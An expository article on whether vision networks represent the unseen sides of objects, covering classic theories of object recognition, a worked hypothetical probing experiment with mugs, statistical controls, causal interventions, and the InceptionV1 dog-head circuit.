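# Whether vision networks store multi-view object representations, and how probing can detect them

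## What a multi-view object representation would be

A multi-view object representation is information that a vision system holds about several sides of one object, including sides that the current image does not show. The system links this information to the object and can use it when the same object appears from another direction. Psychologists and computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether human vision relies on such representations, and the same question now arises for vision networks. A vision network is a program that turns an image into long lists of numbers, called activations, using millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from example images.

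A photograph of a mug whose handle points directly away from the camera shows a cylinder with a rim and perhaps a printed logo. Most people would still expect a handle at the back. It is less clear what a network would have to store to count as "knowing" about the handle, because several quite different things might pass for such knowledge.

### Five claims, from weak to strong

The weakest claim is *view tolerance*, meaning that the network responds to the mug in much the same way from different angles. It could do so by reacting to the colour of the glaze, which looks similar from every side. Such a network might discard the viewing angle.

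A network with a *viewpoint code* represents the direction from which the camera sees the mug. The position of the logo could be enough to determine that direction, so the network can encode that the logo directly faces the camera without encoding anything about the far side of the mug.

*Content of the unseen side* means that the activations for this photograph carry information about the mug's hidden handle, such as its presence, position and shape. A network might meet this condition just by having learned that mugs generally have handles. It would then hold much the same content for every mug, and its activations need not indicate that a second photograph, taken from behind, shows the same mug rather than another one.

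The *link* is a mark in the network that two views, or two patches of an image, belong to one object. The network might link two photographs of a mug just because the glaze matches. The link can also have no effect on later processing, so that the network processes the front view exactly as it would have without the other photograph.

*Reuse*, the strongest claim, is that the network uses information from one view when it processes another. For example, if the photograph from behind shows a chip in the handle, the network would use that information when processing the front view.

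A multi-view object representation needs the last three together: content, link and reuse. The claims are ordered by strength, but a later one can be true without an earlier one, since a network could link two photographs without any viewpoint code.

Depth perception does not belong on the list, although it is easy to confuse with knowledge of an object's far side. In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) count a network as "3D aware" if it encodes the geometry of visible surfaces and represents them consistently across views. A network could meet both conditions without representing the back of a mug. When they tested consistency on objects, they chose pairs of views no more than 120 degrees apart so that some surface would be visible in both.

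### Frame systems and aspect graphs

Minsky (1974) proposed an early and unusually explicit version of this idea in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*. His basic unit was the frame, a data structure that represents a stereotyped situation and has slots called terminals. For vision, he grouped frames into systems, with each frame representing the same thing from a different viewpoint.

His worked example is a cube with a decorated face A on the left and B on the right. When the observer steps to the right, A disappears, B moves into the left position, and a new face C comes into view. Minsky's scheme assigns the existing description of B to the left-face terminal of a second frame and attaches A to an extra terminal for an invisible face. A program that started afresh would lose A and have to work out B again as well as C. If the observer steps back, Minsky's system restores the first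 frame without any new perceptual computation, and C gets an invisible-face terminal in that frame.

Most of the five claims have a counterpart in this small system. The invisible terminal holds content of the unseen side, and restoring A is an example of reuse. Labelled moves such as MOVE-RIGHT keep track of viewpoint by connecting one frame to the next. The shared terminal is the link between views, because different frames can point to one slot, which then stands for the same physical face however the cube appears. Minsky called this sharing the critical point because it lets a system coordinate what it has gathered from different viewpoints.

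Minsky also admitted that he wrote about attaching and linking terminals "as though it were obvious", when it was not. The problem is harder in a trained network, where no slot is labelled and a researcher has to find out whether anything functions as a shared terminal. The scheme does not require a solid model in the head. Minsky argued for connected two-dimensional views for recognition, though he thought them unsatisfactory for planning and for handling objects, where a description in terms of solid forms seemed more natural to him.

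Koenderink and van Doorn (1979) argued in *The internal representation of solid shape with respect to vision* that the internal model of an object must be a function that makes the sensory result of any intended action predictable. For the mug, the model should predict that a quarter-turn round the table would put the handle at the edge of the cylinder. This standard is demanding, and it is useful for networks because it leaves the internal format open.

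The same two researchers are usually credited with the *aspect graph*, although Eggert, Bowyer and Dyer's *Aspect Graphs* traces the concept to several independent roots, including Minsky's cube. The graph has one node for each general view of an object, meaning a view whose arrangement of lines and junctions stays the same under any very small movement of the viewer. An arc joins two neighbouring views and represents a *visual event*, the change from one to the other. For example, as someone walks round the mug, the handle narrows against the side of the cylinder and then disappears, which is a visual event. All the positions from which the handle is completely hidden can share a single node.

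Complete aspect graphs are laborious to compute, so many researchers approximated them by sampling viewing directions on a sphere around the object, some using more than 5,000. A trained network need not contain any such set of views. An experimenter can still use visual events, which mark the point at which the handle disappears from the image, to check whether the activations also stop representing it there.

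### Stored views, combined views and solid parts

Theories of recognition disagree about what a system must store to identify an object from a new angle. On one account, it stores separate views. Edelman and Weinshall (1989), in *A self-organizing multiple-view representation of 3D objects*, built a two-layer network that stored several two-dimensional views of each of ten objects. Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr (1994), in *How are three-dimensional objects represented in the brain?*, describe how experience links the units for individual views in a network of this type. They also describe a version that interpolates between stored views by centring a bell-shaped response curve on each one and taking a weighted sum of the responses to the incoming image. The system recognises the object if the sum passes a threshold. A view far from every stored one produces a low sum, so the system is likely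 to make an error.

Ullman and Basri (1991), in *Recognition by Linear Combinations of Models*, showed that a handful of views can go much further if the system knows which points in them correspond. Let an object turn about a vertical axis, and ignore perspective. A point with horizontal position *x* and depth *z* appears at *x*₁ = *x* in the first view. After a turn of α it appears at *x*₂ = *x* cos α + *z* sin α. Its position after any other turn θ is then

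*x*′ = *a x*₁ + *b x*₂, with *a* = sin(α − θ)/sin α and *b* = sin θ/sin α.

The values of *a* and *b* are the same for every point on the object, and the formula no longer includes depth. A speck of paint at the middle of the front of a mug 4 cm in radius appears at 0 cm in the first view and at 2 cm after the mug turns 30 degrees. For a turn of 60 degrees, *a* is −1 and *b* is about 1.73, so the formula correctly places the speck at 3.46 cm. The system has predicted a view outside the range of the two it started with, without building a solid model.

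The basic scheme needs three views for general rigid rotation, whereas Basri and Ullman put the number for interpolation at about sixty. Their comparison was for a wire-like object whose parts never block one another from view. The scheme only moves points that appear in the stored views, so combining front views of a mug cannot produce a handle hidden behind it. Ullman and Basri therefore proposed separate models for the front and back of an object, and compared these models to Koenderink and van Doorn's aspects.

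The third account describes solid shape. Marr (1977), in *Representing Visual Information*, distinguished a viewer-centred sketch of the visible surfaces from a 3D model organised around the object itself. Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, proposed that people recognise objects as arrangements of at most 36 or so kinds of simple volume, which he called geons. An arc joined to a cylinder makes a cup if it is attached at the side and a pail if it is attached at the top. A parts list taken from an image contains only the parts visible in that image, so the theory does not supply the object's unseen side. When the mug's handle is out of sight, the list contains only a cylinder, which matches part of a cup and part of a pail equally well. Bülthoff and colleagues point out that the description changes whenever parts appear or disappear, so one object needs several descriptions,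 each good for a limited range of views.

*Investigating the Nature of 3D Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Siddiqui, Krueger and Breuel, 2023) turned three such accounts into predictions for trained networks. Its full 3D account assumes that the system recovers a complete model and aligns it with the image, a stronger assumption than Biederman's.

| Account | New views that a network should recognise | Where the hidden handle would be |
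|---|---|---|
| Stored views | Those close to a training view, whatever the axis of rotation | In the stored views that show it |
| Linear combination | Rotations about the axes that the training views cover | In a separate model for the back |
| 3D parts (Biederman) | Those that reveal the same parts | In a remembered description that includes it |
| Full 3D model | All views, after only a couple of training views | In the model, once training views have shown it |

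How well linear combination should generalise to new views depends on the version. Bülthoff and colleagues expect the version in which the horizontal and vertical positions of points share a common set of basis measurements to generalise perfectly, just as a 3D model would. Perfect recognition from new angles would therefore not prove that a network contained a 3D model.

The same ambiguity arose in experiments on people. Bülthoff and colleagues report a study by Tarr and Pinker in which people learned unfamiliar objects from one viewpoint and then practised naming them from a few others. At first, people responded more slowly and less accurately the further an object was turned from the original view. With practice this effect almost disappeared, as if they had formed a description independent of viewpoint. But when the experimenters showed new angles without warning, responses again became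 slower and less accurate with distance from the nearest practised view, so practice had apparently added more stored views. Biederman and a colleague later named three conditions under which viewpoint should not matter. *Testing conditions for viewpoint invariance in object recognition* reports experiments that met all three, yet recognition still became slower and less accurate as the angle between views grew.

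View tolerance is weak evidence of how a network represents objects, because either a distinctive local feature or a large enough set of stored views can produce it. This doesn't establish which representation a network uses.

### Three sources of knowledge about an unseen side

People can't see the back of a mug when they look at it from the front, but they still experience it as a whole, solid object. Psychologists call the process that may fill in the missing part *amodal completion*, in which a person perceives the hidden part as present without seeing it. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) reviews the evidence, including priming experiments in which a partly covered shape affects later responses the way the complete shape would, rather than the way its visible fragments would. Those experiments concern shapes hidden behind other things,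 so they are only indirect evidence about how people perceive the back of a mug.

Peters and Kriegeskorte mention that information about the missing part can come from general knowledge of images and shapes, and from what the observer saw of the object moments earlier. For a network, it helps to separate three sources.

A network may fill in the unseen parts of an object from the regularities of its category. Nearly all mugs have a handle, so a network trained on thousands of them may supply one for a mug it has never seen. Minsky's frames work similarly, since their terminals normally start with loosely attached default values that better information can replace. Defaults fail on exceptions, so the network would wrongly give a Japanese tea cup a handle.

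Another is memory of a particular object, stored in the weights. If the training images showed this exact mug from all sides, the network might be able to recall the chip in its handle from the front view alone. Stored-view theories are mostly about this kind of knowledge, which is available only for objects covered in training.

The remaining source is another image in the current input. When the network receives photographs of the back and front together, information about the chip reaches the processing of the front view through the activations, without any change to the weights. This is the nearest equivalent to Minsky's face A, which stays attached to its invisible terminal after the observer moves. Peters and Kriegeskorte argued that feedforward networks, which analyse each frame separately, cannot use earlier frames to interpret the current one. This is true of a network that takes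 one image at a time, which has only its weights to draw on, but the argument does not apply to networks that take in several images together.

The mere fact that the mug has a handle could come from any of the three. The chip is more informative because, if the mug is new to the network and no general rule predicts the chip, information about it can only come from another image.

### Layers, patches and training

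Vision networks compute in layers, each of which transforms the activations of the previous one. A *convolutional network* slides small filters across the image, so units in early layers respond to small regions and units in later layers respond to larger ones. A *vision transformer* cuts the image into squares, often 16 pixels on a side, and represents each square by a vector called a *patch token*. At every layer the tokens exchange information through an operation called attention, so a token that began as a piece of rim can come to carry information about the whole mug. The handle has no patch of its own in the photograph, so any information the network holds about it must be in the tokens for other parts of the picture, or in an extra token that summarises the whole image.

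El Banani and colleagues compared networks with several kinds of training, and five of these recur in the research on object views:

- A *supervised classifier* learns to output the category label that comes with each training image.
- *DINOv2* learns without labels: one copy of the network learns to match the output of a second, slowly changing copy that receives different crops of the same image, and also to match it on patches that the first copy cannot see.
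- *MAE*, short for masked autoencoder, learns to reconstruct the pixels of an image after the training procedure has removed most of its patches.
- *CLIP* learns from pictures with captions, and gives a picture and its own caption similar vectors and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones.
- A *diffusion model* such as Stable Diffusion learns to remove noise from images, usually with a caption as a guide, and can then generate a picture from pure noise.

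None of these tasks directly requires a network to work out what the far side of an object in a photograph looks like. The patches MAE has to restore belong to the same view as the patches it keeps, and the crops for DINOv2 come from a single picture, and so from one camera position. If such a network represents anything about the handle behind the mug, it probably learned this as a by-product of training on many mugs facing in many directions.

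## How to test whether a network holds an object's unseen side

A mug's handle is a poor test case because a network trained on many mugs can predict one from what mugs usually look like. A better test gives each mug a hidden feature that no general rule predicts. The experiment described here is hypothetical and illustrates this approach.

An experimenter wants to find out whether a trained network's activations for a front view of a mug encode the colour of its unseen back. The experimenter renders 500 mugs of identical shape, each with a unique abstract pattern on the front and a back coloured red or blue by coin toss. The experimenter then makes four front views of each mug, with different lighting and slightly different camera angles, and checks that none of them shows any of the coloured back. The network's training images showed these same mugs from all sides, including side views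 in which the edges of both the pattern and the coloured area are visible. Without those side views, the training images would have contained no evidence of which colour goes with which pattern.

The standard tool is a *linear probe*. Let *h*₁ to *h_d* be the activations for one front view, for example the average of its patch tokens at one layer. The probe computes a score *s* and turns it into a probability:

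*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w_d h_d* + *b*

p(red) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

The probe predicts "red" if *s* is above zero. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the known colours as well as possible, while the network's weights stay frozen. The probe can use only one direction in activation space, which *w* defines. It succeeds if the activations for red-backed mugs lie further along that direction than those for blue-backed mugs.

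### Splitting the images by mug

Suppose the experimenter trains the probe on three front views of every mug and tests it on the fourth. The probe could then score close to 100% on a network that holds nothing about the backs. The probe itself could learn in training to pair a spiral marking with the answer "red", and the same spiral appears again in the test. With 768 activations per image and only 500 mugs, a linear probe generally has enough parameters to fit any assignment of colours.

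Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise in this way. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language network called ELMo. For comparison, they also trained probes on a *control task*, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with a hidden layer between input and output, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. They called the difference between the two scores *selectivity*. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the MLP, so the MLP's near-perfect score on the real tags was little evidence of what ELMo had encoded.

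The colours of the mugs' backs are random labels, like the random tags Hewitt and Liang gave to words. They note that a probe can do no better than chance on words that were missing from its training data. The experimenter can likewise keep the test mugs out of the probe's training data by splitting the images by object, training the probe on 400 mugs and testing it on the other 100. The probe must then find a direction that separates red backs from blue ones among the 400 training mugs and also works for the test mugs, whose backs it has no information about. If it classifies the test mugs better than chance, the information about their backs can only have come from the network's own training.

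The mug test differs from a control task because its random pairing was in the network's training images, and the experimenter is testing whether the network learned it. In a control task, the random labels are assumed to be absent from the representation, so only the probe could have learned them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions that assumption, but it is reasonable for tags invented after ELMo's training.

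### Controls

A network whose training images never showed the backs must score 50%, apart from luck. The coin toss for a test mug is independent of everything that goes into the prediction: the mug's front view, the network's weights, and the other mugs used to train the probe. Any answer the probe gives therefore has a 50% chance of being right. This holds for a probe of any size, so the experimenter doesn't have to worry that a powerful probe will produce a false success.

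If such a network scores above 50% by more than chance would explain, the front views probably contain clues to the answer. A red back, for example, might cast a faint reflection on the table or tint the inside of the rim. The cleanest check is to train a second copy of the network on the same mugs without showing it their backs, but this takes a lot of compute for a large network. Several other controls need less compute.

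One baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Such a network can do surprisingly well on properties that are visible in the image. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) used linear probes on DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, to read the positions of people and animals in cartoon scenes. With the trained network, the probes accounted for 88% of the variation in position (*R*² = 0.88). With the untrained one, *R*² was 0.41 for people and 0.17 for the smaller animals. Tuning the penalty on large probe weights raised the untrained network's overall score to 0.66, so a badly tuned probe on the baseline would have made the benefit of training look larger than it was.

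An untrained network's random weights scramble an image but preserve some of its information. Kutluozen and colleagues show mathematically that, with enough random features, a linear probe can recover almost any property that varies smoothly with the input. The result of a coin toss for an unfamiliar mug does not vary smoothly with the image, so the untrained network should score 50% in the mug test. A higher score would suggest that the images leak information about the toss.

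A probe can test for the same leak at an earlier stage, in the input embedding, which is the list of numbers that represents each patch before the first layer processes it. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) shows why this comparison matters, using text. Other researchers had predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of the language model Llama-2 with an *R*² of 0.88 to 0.91, and had taken this as evidence of an internal model of the world. Barenholtz ran the same kind of probe on fixed word vectors, which record only which words tend to occur together, and got 0.50 to 0.59. The word vectors therefore gave more than half of Llama-2's *R*² without any processing of context. If a probe on the mugs' patch embeddings already scores 58%, a visible clue is the likely reason.

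The experimenter can also shuffle the colour labels among the mugs at random, train a new probe and record its score, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of these scores shows how well a probe can score by chance with this number of mugs. All four views of a mug must keep the same label in each shuffle. If the experimenter shuffled the labels image by image, the scores would cluster too tightly around 50%, and a score that chance could easily produce would look significant. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) combines shuffled labels with a split by object in its probes of objects built from coloured blocks.

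### How many mugs the test needs

Suppose the probe gets 58% of the 400 test images right. If the images were independent, the standard error of a score at chance level would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. The result would be 8 / 2.5 = 3.2 standard errors above chance. Luck alone produces a score that high less than once in a thousand tries.

The test set contains 100 mugs, each in four nearly identical views. If the probe always gives the same answer for all four views of a mug, there are only 100 independent results. The standard error is then √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, so an accuracy of 58% is only 1.6 standard errors above chance. A probe of a network with no information about the mugs' backs would score at least that high about one time in eighteen.

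Answers on different views of the same mug are usually partly correlated. If *r* is the correlation between correct answers on two views of the same mug, then 400 images, four of each mug, give about as much information as 400 / (1 + 3*r*) independent ones. With *r* = 0.5 that is 160, which puts the result at about 2.0 standard errors. More views of the same mugs would add little, so it is better to render more mugs.

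Researchers usually probe many layers, which also makes it more likely that one will score well by luck. If twelve layers gave independent results, the chance that at least one of them reached 1.6 standard errors would be nearly one half. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the true chance is lower, but it is still well above the one in eighteen for a single layer. Barenholtz avoided this problem by choosing the layer with data held out from the training items, before scoring it on the test items. The same method would work for the mugs.

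### Two photographs and two mugs

The test so far concerns memory in the weights. A different version tests whether a network that takes in several images can carry information from one view of an object to another. Here the mugs must be new to the network. The first photograph shows the fronts of two mugs, and the second shows their backs. Each mug has a distinctively shaped rim that is visible from both sides. The experimenter randomizes the mugs' positions between photographs, so the rim is the only clue to which back belongs to which front. The probe receives only the patch tokens that cover one mug in the first photograph and must predict the colour of that mug's back.

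A high score would not be enough to show a link between the two views. The network might spread the overall colour of the second photograph through all the tokens of the first, without keeping track of which mug the colour came from. Two coin tosses give four equally likely combinations of backs. When both backs are red or both are blue, this general leakage is enough for the right answer. When the colours differ, it leaves the probe guessing. The overall score would be

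½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%,

even though the network had linked nothing to anything.

The experimenter should therefore train and test the probe on mixed pairs only. With general leakage alone, the probe then scores 50%. It can score higher only if one mug's tokens carry "red" while the other's, in the same photograph, carry "blue". The experimenter can also swap the two rims in the second photograph without moving the coloured backs. If the network uses the rims to link the views, the probe's two answers should swap too.

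The probe must have no access to tokens from the second photograph, because a sufficiently flexible probe given both sets could match the rims itself. If it is given only the front tokens, a good score on mixed pairs means that the network has moved the colour into its representation of the correct mug. This establishes content and link. Reuse also requires that later processing depend on the colour, which a probe cannot show.

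### Reading a failure

If the probe stays at 50%, the back colour may be absent from the activations, or it may be there in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, tried to separate these possibilities for depth, using probes of increasing power on the same frozen features. Their linear probe and their MLP both read one patch position at a time, but the MLP can combine the activations at that position non-linearly. The strongest probe is a DPT decoder, a larger network that combines information from patches across the whole image.

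The researchers used indoor photographs with measured depth. Each score is the proportion of pixels whose predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The comparison includes iBOT, which combines the kinds of training used for DINOv2 and MAE.

| Network | Linear probe | MLP | DPT decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | 0.916 | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| iBOT-L | 0.820 | 0.838 | 0.852 |
| MAE-L | 0.603 | 0.639 | 0.702 |

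For DINOv2, the linear probe recovers nearly everything that the strongest probe does. For MAE, the DPT decoder scores about 10 points higher than the linear probe, and most of that gain is over the MLP. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MAE spreads its information about depth across many patches. Testing with only the linear probe would underestimate what can be recovered from MAE, though MAE remains far behind DINOv2 even with the DPT decoder.

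Some of the 10-point improvement may also come from the decoder itself, which combines patches and can learn to estimate depth from clues visible in the photograph. Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with their MLP. The mug test avoids it because no probe can work out a coin toss from the front of an unfamiliar mug. The experimenter can therefore go from the linear probe to the MLP and then to the DPT decoder, and any reliable success still comes from the network. However, a larger probe needs more mugs to train on and may miss a weak signal when there are only 400.

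The choice of layer also affects what a probe can find. In DINOv2-L, which has 24 layers, Zhou and colleagues got the best readings of surface orientation from layer 18 and of depth from layer 21. The last layer was best for labelling the kinds of thing in the scene. A researcher who probed only the last layer for the back of a mug might therefore miss information held in an earlier one.

A probe can fail even when the network has memorised the answer. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes the closest equivalent of the mug test in text. It trained language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a random birthday, university, employer and other details. Some models received one biography per person, always with the facts in the same order, and learned to reproduce the text almost perfectly. Yet a nearly linear probe for the employer was only about 2% accurate just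 after the person's name. Its accuracy stayed at that level until the word right before the employer's name, where it jumped to 100%. The model had apparently tied the employer to the preceding facts and not to the person.

The researchers also trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and then asked about the other half. After training on single biographies, a model answered 9.7% of these questions correctly. With five differently worded and reordered biographies for each person, the figure rose to 96.6%, and the probe could read nearly all the facts right after the name. Similarly, a network might be able to produce a mug's red back after receiving a side view, even though a probe could not read red from its activations for the front alone. The probe's failure on front views would not show that the network had failed to store the color. The experiment also suggests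 that varied training views might matter more than how often each mug appears in training, although a text experiment cannot establish this for vision.

### What a successful linear probe proves

A linear probe can score equally well whether a property accounts for most of the variation in the activations or is a minor component of a much larger and more complicated structure. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore argue that a good score doesn't show that the property is one of the main dimensions along which the network organises its inputs, though researchers often interpret it that way.

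They therefore reversed the ordinary probe, which predicts the property from the activations, and predicted the activations from the properties instead. *Reverse predictivity* is the share of all variation in the activations that the properties can predict. Suppose the activations are 100 numbers that vary equally, and one gives the property exactly while the other 99 are unrelated to it. The ordinary probe then has an *R*² of 1, but the reverse predictivity is only 1/100.

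A simulation showed the same contrast between networks. Two hidden variables could be read out linearly almost perfectly from both a trained network and a wide network with random weights, but the reverse score was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.99 for the trained one. For the cartoon scenes, where linear probes had reached 0.88 on DINOv3, the reverse score was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the corresponding untrained network. Training had clearly made the positions account for more of the representation, but most of the variation came from something else.

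In the mug test, a low reverse score would not be evidence that the network fails to store the colour of the mug's back. The mug also has a marking, a size, a position and a degree of shine, so a network could store the back's colour reliably even if that colour accounted for very little of the variation in its activations. The work of Kutluozen and colleagues does, however, limit what a researcher can conclude from a successful probe about the network's overall organisation.

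Their other check is more useful here. They drew the same scenes in a second visual style, trained the probe on one style and tested it on the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained DINOv3, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one, so the direction the probe found was partly specific to the style. For the mugs, an experimenter could train the probe on plain renderings and test it on mugs in a kitchen, or test it from camera positions outside its training range, as *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) does for viewing direction.

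To examine the geometry in another way, Zhou and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the weight matrix *W* of their trained linear probe, which writes it as *W* = *UΣV*ᵀ. The columns of *V* are directions in activation space, ordered by how strongly the probe responds to them. The researchers kept only the part of the activations that lies along the first *k* directions and fed it to the same probe without retraining it. With 32 directions, MAE retained more than 98% of its linear score, while DINOv2 needed 64 or more. The score fell below 0.18 when they instead used random directions or the part of the activations that was left over.

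They call this a subspace intervention, but it doesn't test what the network uses, because the altered activations go only to the probe and not to the network's later layers. Part of the result also follows from the algebra, since the leftover activations lack exactly the directions the probe responds to most strongly. The mug probe is an extreme case because it has a single row of weights and so reads only one direction. Projecting the activations onto that direction leaves every answer unchanged, and removing it makes all the answers the same. Both would happen even if the probe had been trained on noise. The depth result is still informative because it shows that a linear probe can read depth from only a few directions.

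### Changing the activations

To find out whether a network uses information, a researcher has to change its activations and let the rest of the network run. The test also requires an output that should depend on that information. Suppose a network receives the front view of a mug and chooses which of two photographs, one of a red back and one of a blue back, shows the mug's other side. Let **u** be the direction the linear probe found, scaled to length 1.

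*Ablation* removes the differences between images along **u**, by setting every image's position on it to the average, or disables a larger component such as an attention head. If the network depends on **u**, removing it should make the network's choices fall towards 50%, but the network should still recognise the marking. Removing a random direction of similar importance shows how much of the drop comes from general damage. If there is no drop, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

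*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of the network into another. The researcher runs the network on a red-backed mug and on a blue-backed one, then repeats the second run with some of its tokens replaced by those from the first. If the network's choice changes from blue to red, the copied tokens influence it. However, those tokens also encode the red-backed mug's marking, and later layers may look up the colour from the marking. Copying only the component along **u** helps to distinguish this possibility from the tokens storing the colour itself.

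*Steering* adds a multiple *a* of a direction **u** to the activations **h**, giving **h** + *a***u**. Steering the activations for a blue-backed mug towards red should change the network's choice, and a larger *a* should have a stronger effect until the activations become so unusual that the output breaks down. *Beyond the Training Cameras* includes an intervention on viewing direction in a diffusion transformer, a diffusion model built from transformer layers. Kutluozen and colleagues expect directions from representations that score low on their checks to steer well on familiar images and less well on new combinations or styles, but they did not test this.

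Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing and activation patching in one vision transformer. They trained it to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, which it did without error. Each grid square coincided with an image patch, so they knew which tokens covered which shape. They took an image with two shapes, A and B, and made a copy without B.

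In the middle layers, copying shape A's token from the first run into the second changed the network's answer from one to two, even though A is present in both images. The token evidently carried something about the total, yet linear probes read the count poorly from such tokens at this stage. In the final layers, the probes read the count from the shapes' tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens had no effect. Similarly, by the middle layers probes could read the count from the extra token that summarises the image, but copying that token changed the answer only in layers near the end.

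Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images and found the same general pattern, although with three or four shapes the patched network often failed to reach the full count. The experiment covers only one small network and a very artificial task. Part of the result is also less surprising than it sounds, because a standard vision transformer takes its answer from the summary token alone, so the other tokens cannot affect the output after the last layer. The middle-layer result is still a reason not to use a probe to decide where to intervene, since the tokens with the clearest information were not the ones that affected the answer.

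*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* reports a related gap in a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, which takes both images and text. The test images showed objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks from two opposite sides. The model gave the correct number of blocks of every colour for 3.0% of objects, while a probe on the visual features at the input to its language component recovered all the counts for 65.0%. Training the language component on 800 examples, with the visual part frozen, raised the model's own score to 68.6%. The visual features had therefore contained usable information that the original model mostly failed to turn into an answer. Almost every block was visible in at least one image, so the probe did not have to recover anything unseen.

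Many image encoders, such as DINOv2, produce only vectors, so they have no natural output on which to measure the effect of a change. A probe can still find the mug's back colour, but testing whether the network uses it requires a further task, such as choosing the matching back or drawing the mug from behind. The result will then partly reflect whatever the researchers added to perform that task.

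### Published tests that come close

Searches of preprints on probing and on amodal completion found no published test that decodes an object's far side from frozen features. The closest experiments study objects that face the camera but are partly covered.

*Foreseeing the Invisible* (2026) describes a system that completes the outlines of fossil leaves. When the researchers froze the pretrained network and trained only a DPT decoder on top, the system drew a smooth, rough ellipse around each specimen instead of the particular leaf's shape. It did better after they retrained the whole network. They suggest that the decoder could not turn the frozen tokens into knowledge of leaf shapes. A simpler explanation fits the result equally well: the tokens held no such knowledge.

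*Learnable Shape Prototypes with Occlusion-Geometry-Guided Injection for Amodal Instance Segmentation* (2026) keeps DINOv2 frozen and predicts the full outlines of objects partly hidden behind others. It adds trained components that learn typical shapes, so a correct outline may come more from them than from DINOv2. Neither system uses objects whose hidden features are randomly assigned, so both can succeed by relying on what is typical of the category.

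*MindSet* (2024) provides test images that can be used without a probe. They include shapes partly covered by another shape, and matching shapes with a notch cut out where the cover would be. If a network completes the covered shape, its activations for the whole shape should be closer to those for the covered shape than to those for the notched one. This comparison could show that the network itself completes the shape, whereas a trained decoder might add the completion. No similar pair of images exists for the back of a mug, because two mugs that differ only at the back can look identical from the front.

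## Separate detectors for separate views in InceptionV1

A probe reads a property from a whole layer of activations. Researchers can also study single units and the weights between them, which may show how a network reaches the same answer from several views of an object. A well-known example comes from InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014 that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. About a hundred of those categories are kinds of dog, and many of the network's units respond to parts of dogs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced a group of these units that responds to dog heads facing left and right.

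### The dog-head circuit

Each unit in a convolutional network produces a map of where a certain pattern occurs in the image. A *circuit* is a set of units and the weights that connect them. The dog-head circuit runs through mixed3b, mixed4a, mixed4b and mixed4c, four consecutive layers in the middle of the network. Olah and colleagues drew it with fourteen units, most of them in mixed4a and mixed4b.

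Over three layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for those facing right. Units in each pathway excite later units that detect the same direction and inhibit those that detect the opposite direction. Some later units have positive weights from both pathways, so they respond to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

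A simplified version, with every weight set to +1 or −1, shows what the negative weights do. Let *l* and *r* be the responses of an early left-facing unit and an early right-facing unit at one place in the image. InceptionV1 replaces negative totals with zero, so the next layer computes

*L* = max(0, *l* − *r*) and *R* = max(0, *r* − *l*),

and the union unit adds them: *U* = *L* + *R*. For a left-facing head that looks slightly ambiguous, *l* might be 1 and *r* might be 0.4. Then *L* is 0.6 and *R* is 0, so the weak right-facing response has disappeared. For the mirror image, *l* and *r* change places and *U* is again 0.6. If both early units respond at full strength in the same place, they cancel and *U* is 0. Olah and colleagues note that the circuit therefore has some of the properties of XOR, the logical operation "one or the other but not both".

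Each real connection is a small grid of weights, because the position of the earlier response also matters. Units for a head with a neck, for instance, respond only when the head is on the correct side. In the connections to the union unit, the positive weights extend from the centre in one direction for left-facing heads and in the opposite direction for right-facing heads, which brings the snouts to the same point. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows this flip in the weights.

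Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had separated the two directions, since a cruder detector, such as a unit that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, could have worked. They also mention that parts of heads influence the later head detectors through more direct routes that bypass both pathways.

### Evidence for the circuit

The evidence for the circuit comes mainly from *feature visualisation*, *dataset examples* and the network's weights. Feature visualisation adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to make a unit respond as strongly as possible. Dataset examples are ImageNet photographs that produce a strong response.

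Olah's slides for a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, explain why dataset examples are not enough to identify what a unit detects. Unit 409 in mixed4b responds to photographs of dogs' heads, but so would a snout detector or a detector for fur found only on heads. The unit's feature visualisation shows snout, eyes and fur arranged together, which suggests that it detects whole heads. The visualisation of the pose-invariant dog-head unit described in *Zoom In* has a geometry that no real head could have. This suggests that the unit responds to parts from several views even if they don't fit together as one solid head, although maximising a unit's response can also produce images unlike the network's normal inputs.

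The weights are partly an approximation. Many of the units belong to branches with two consecutive convolutions, and Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together, leaving out the step between them that sets negative values to zero.

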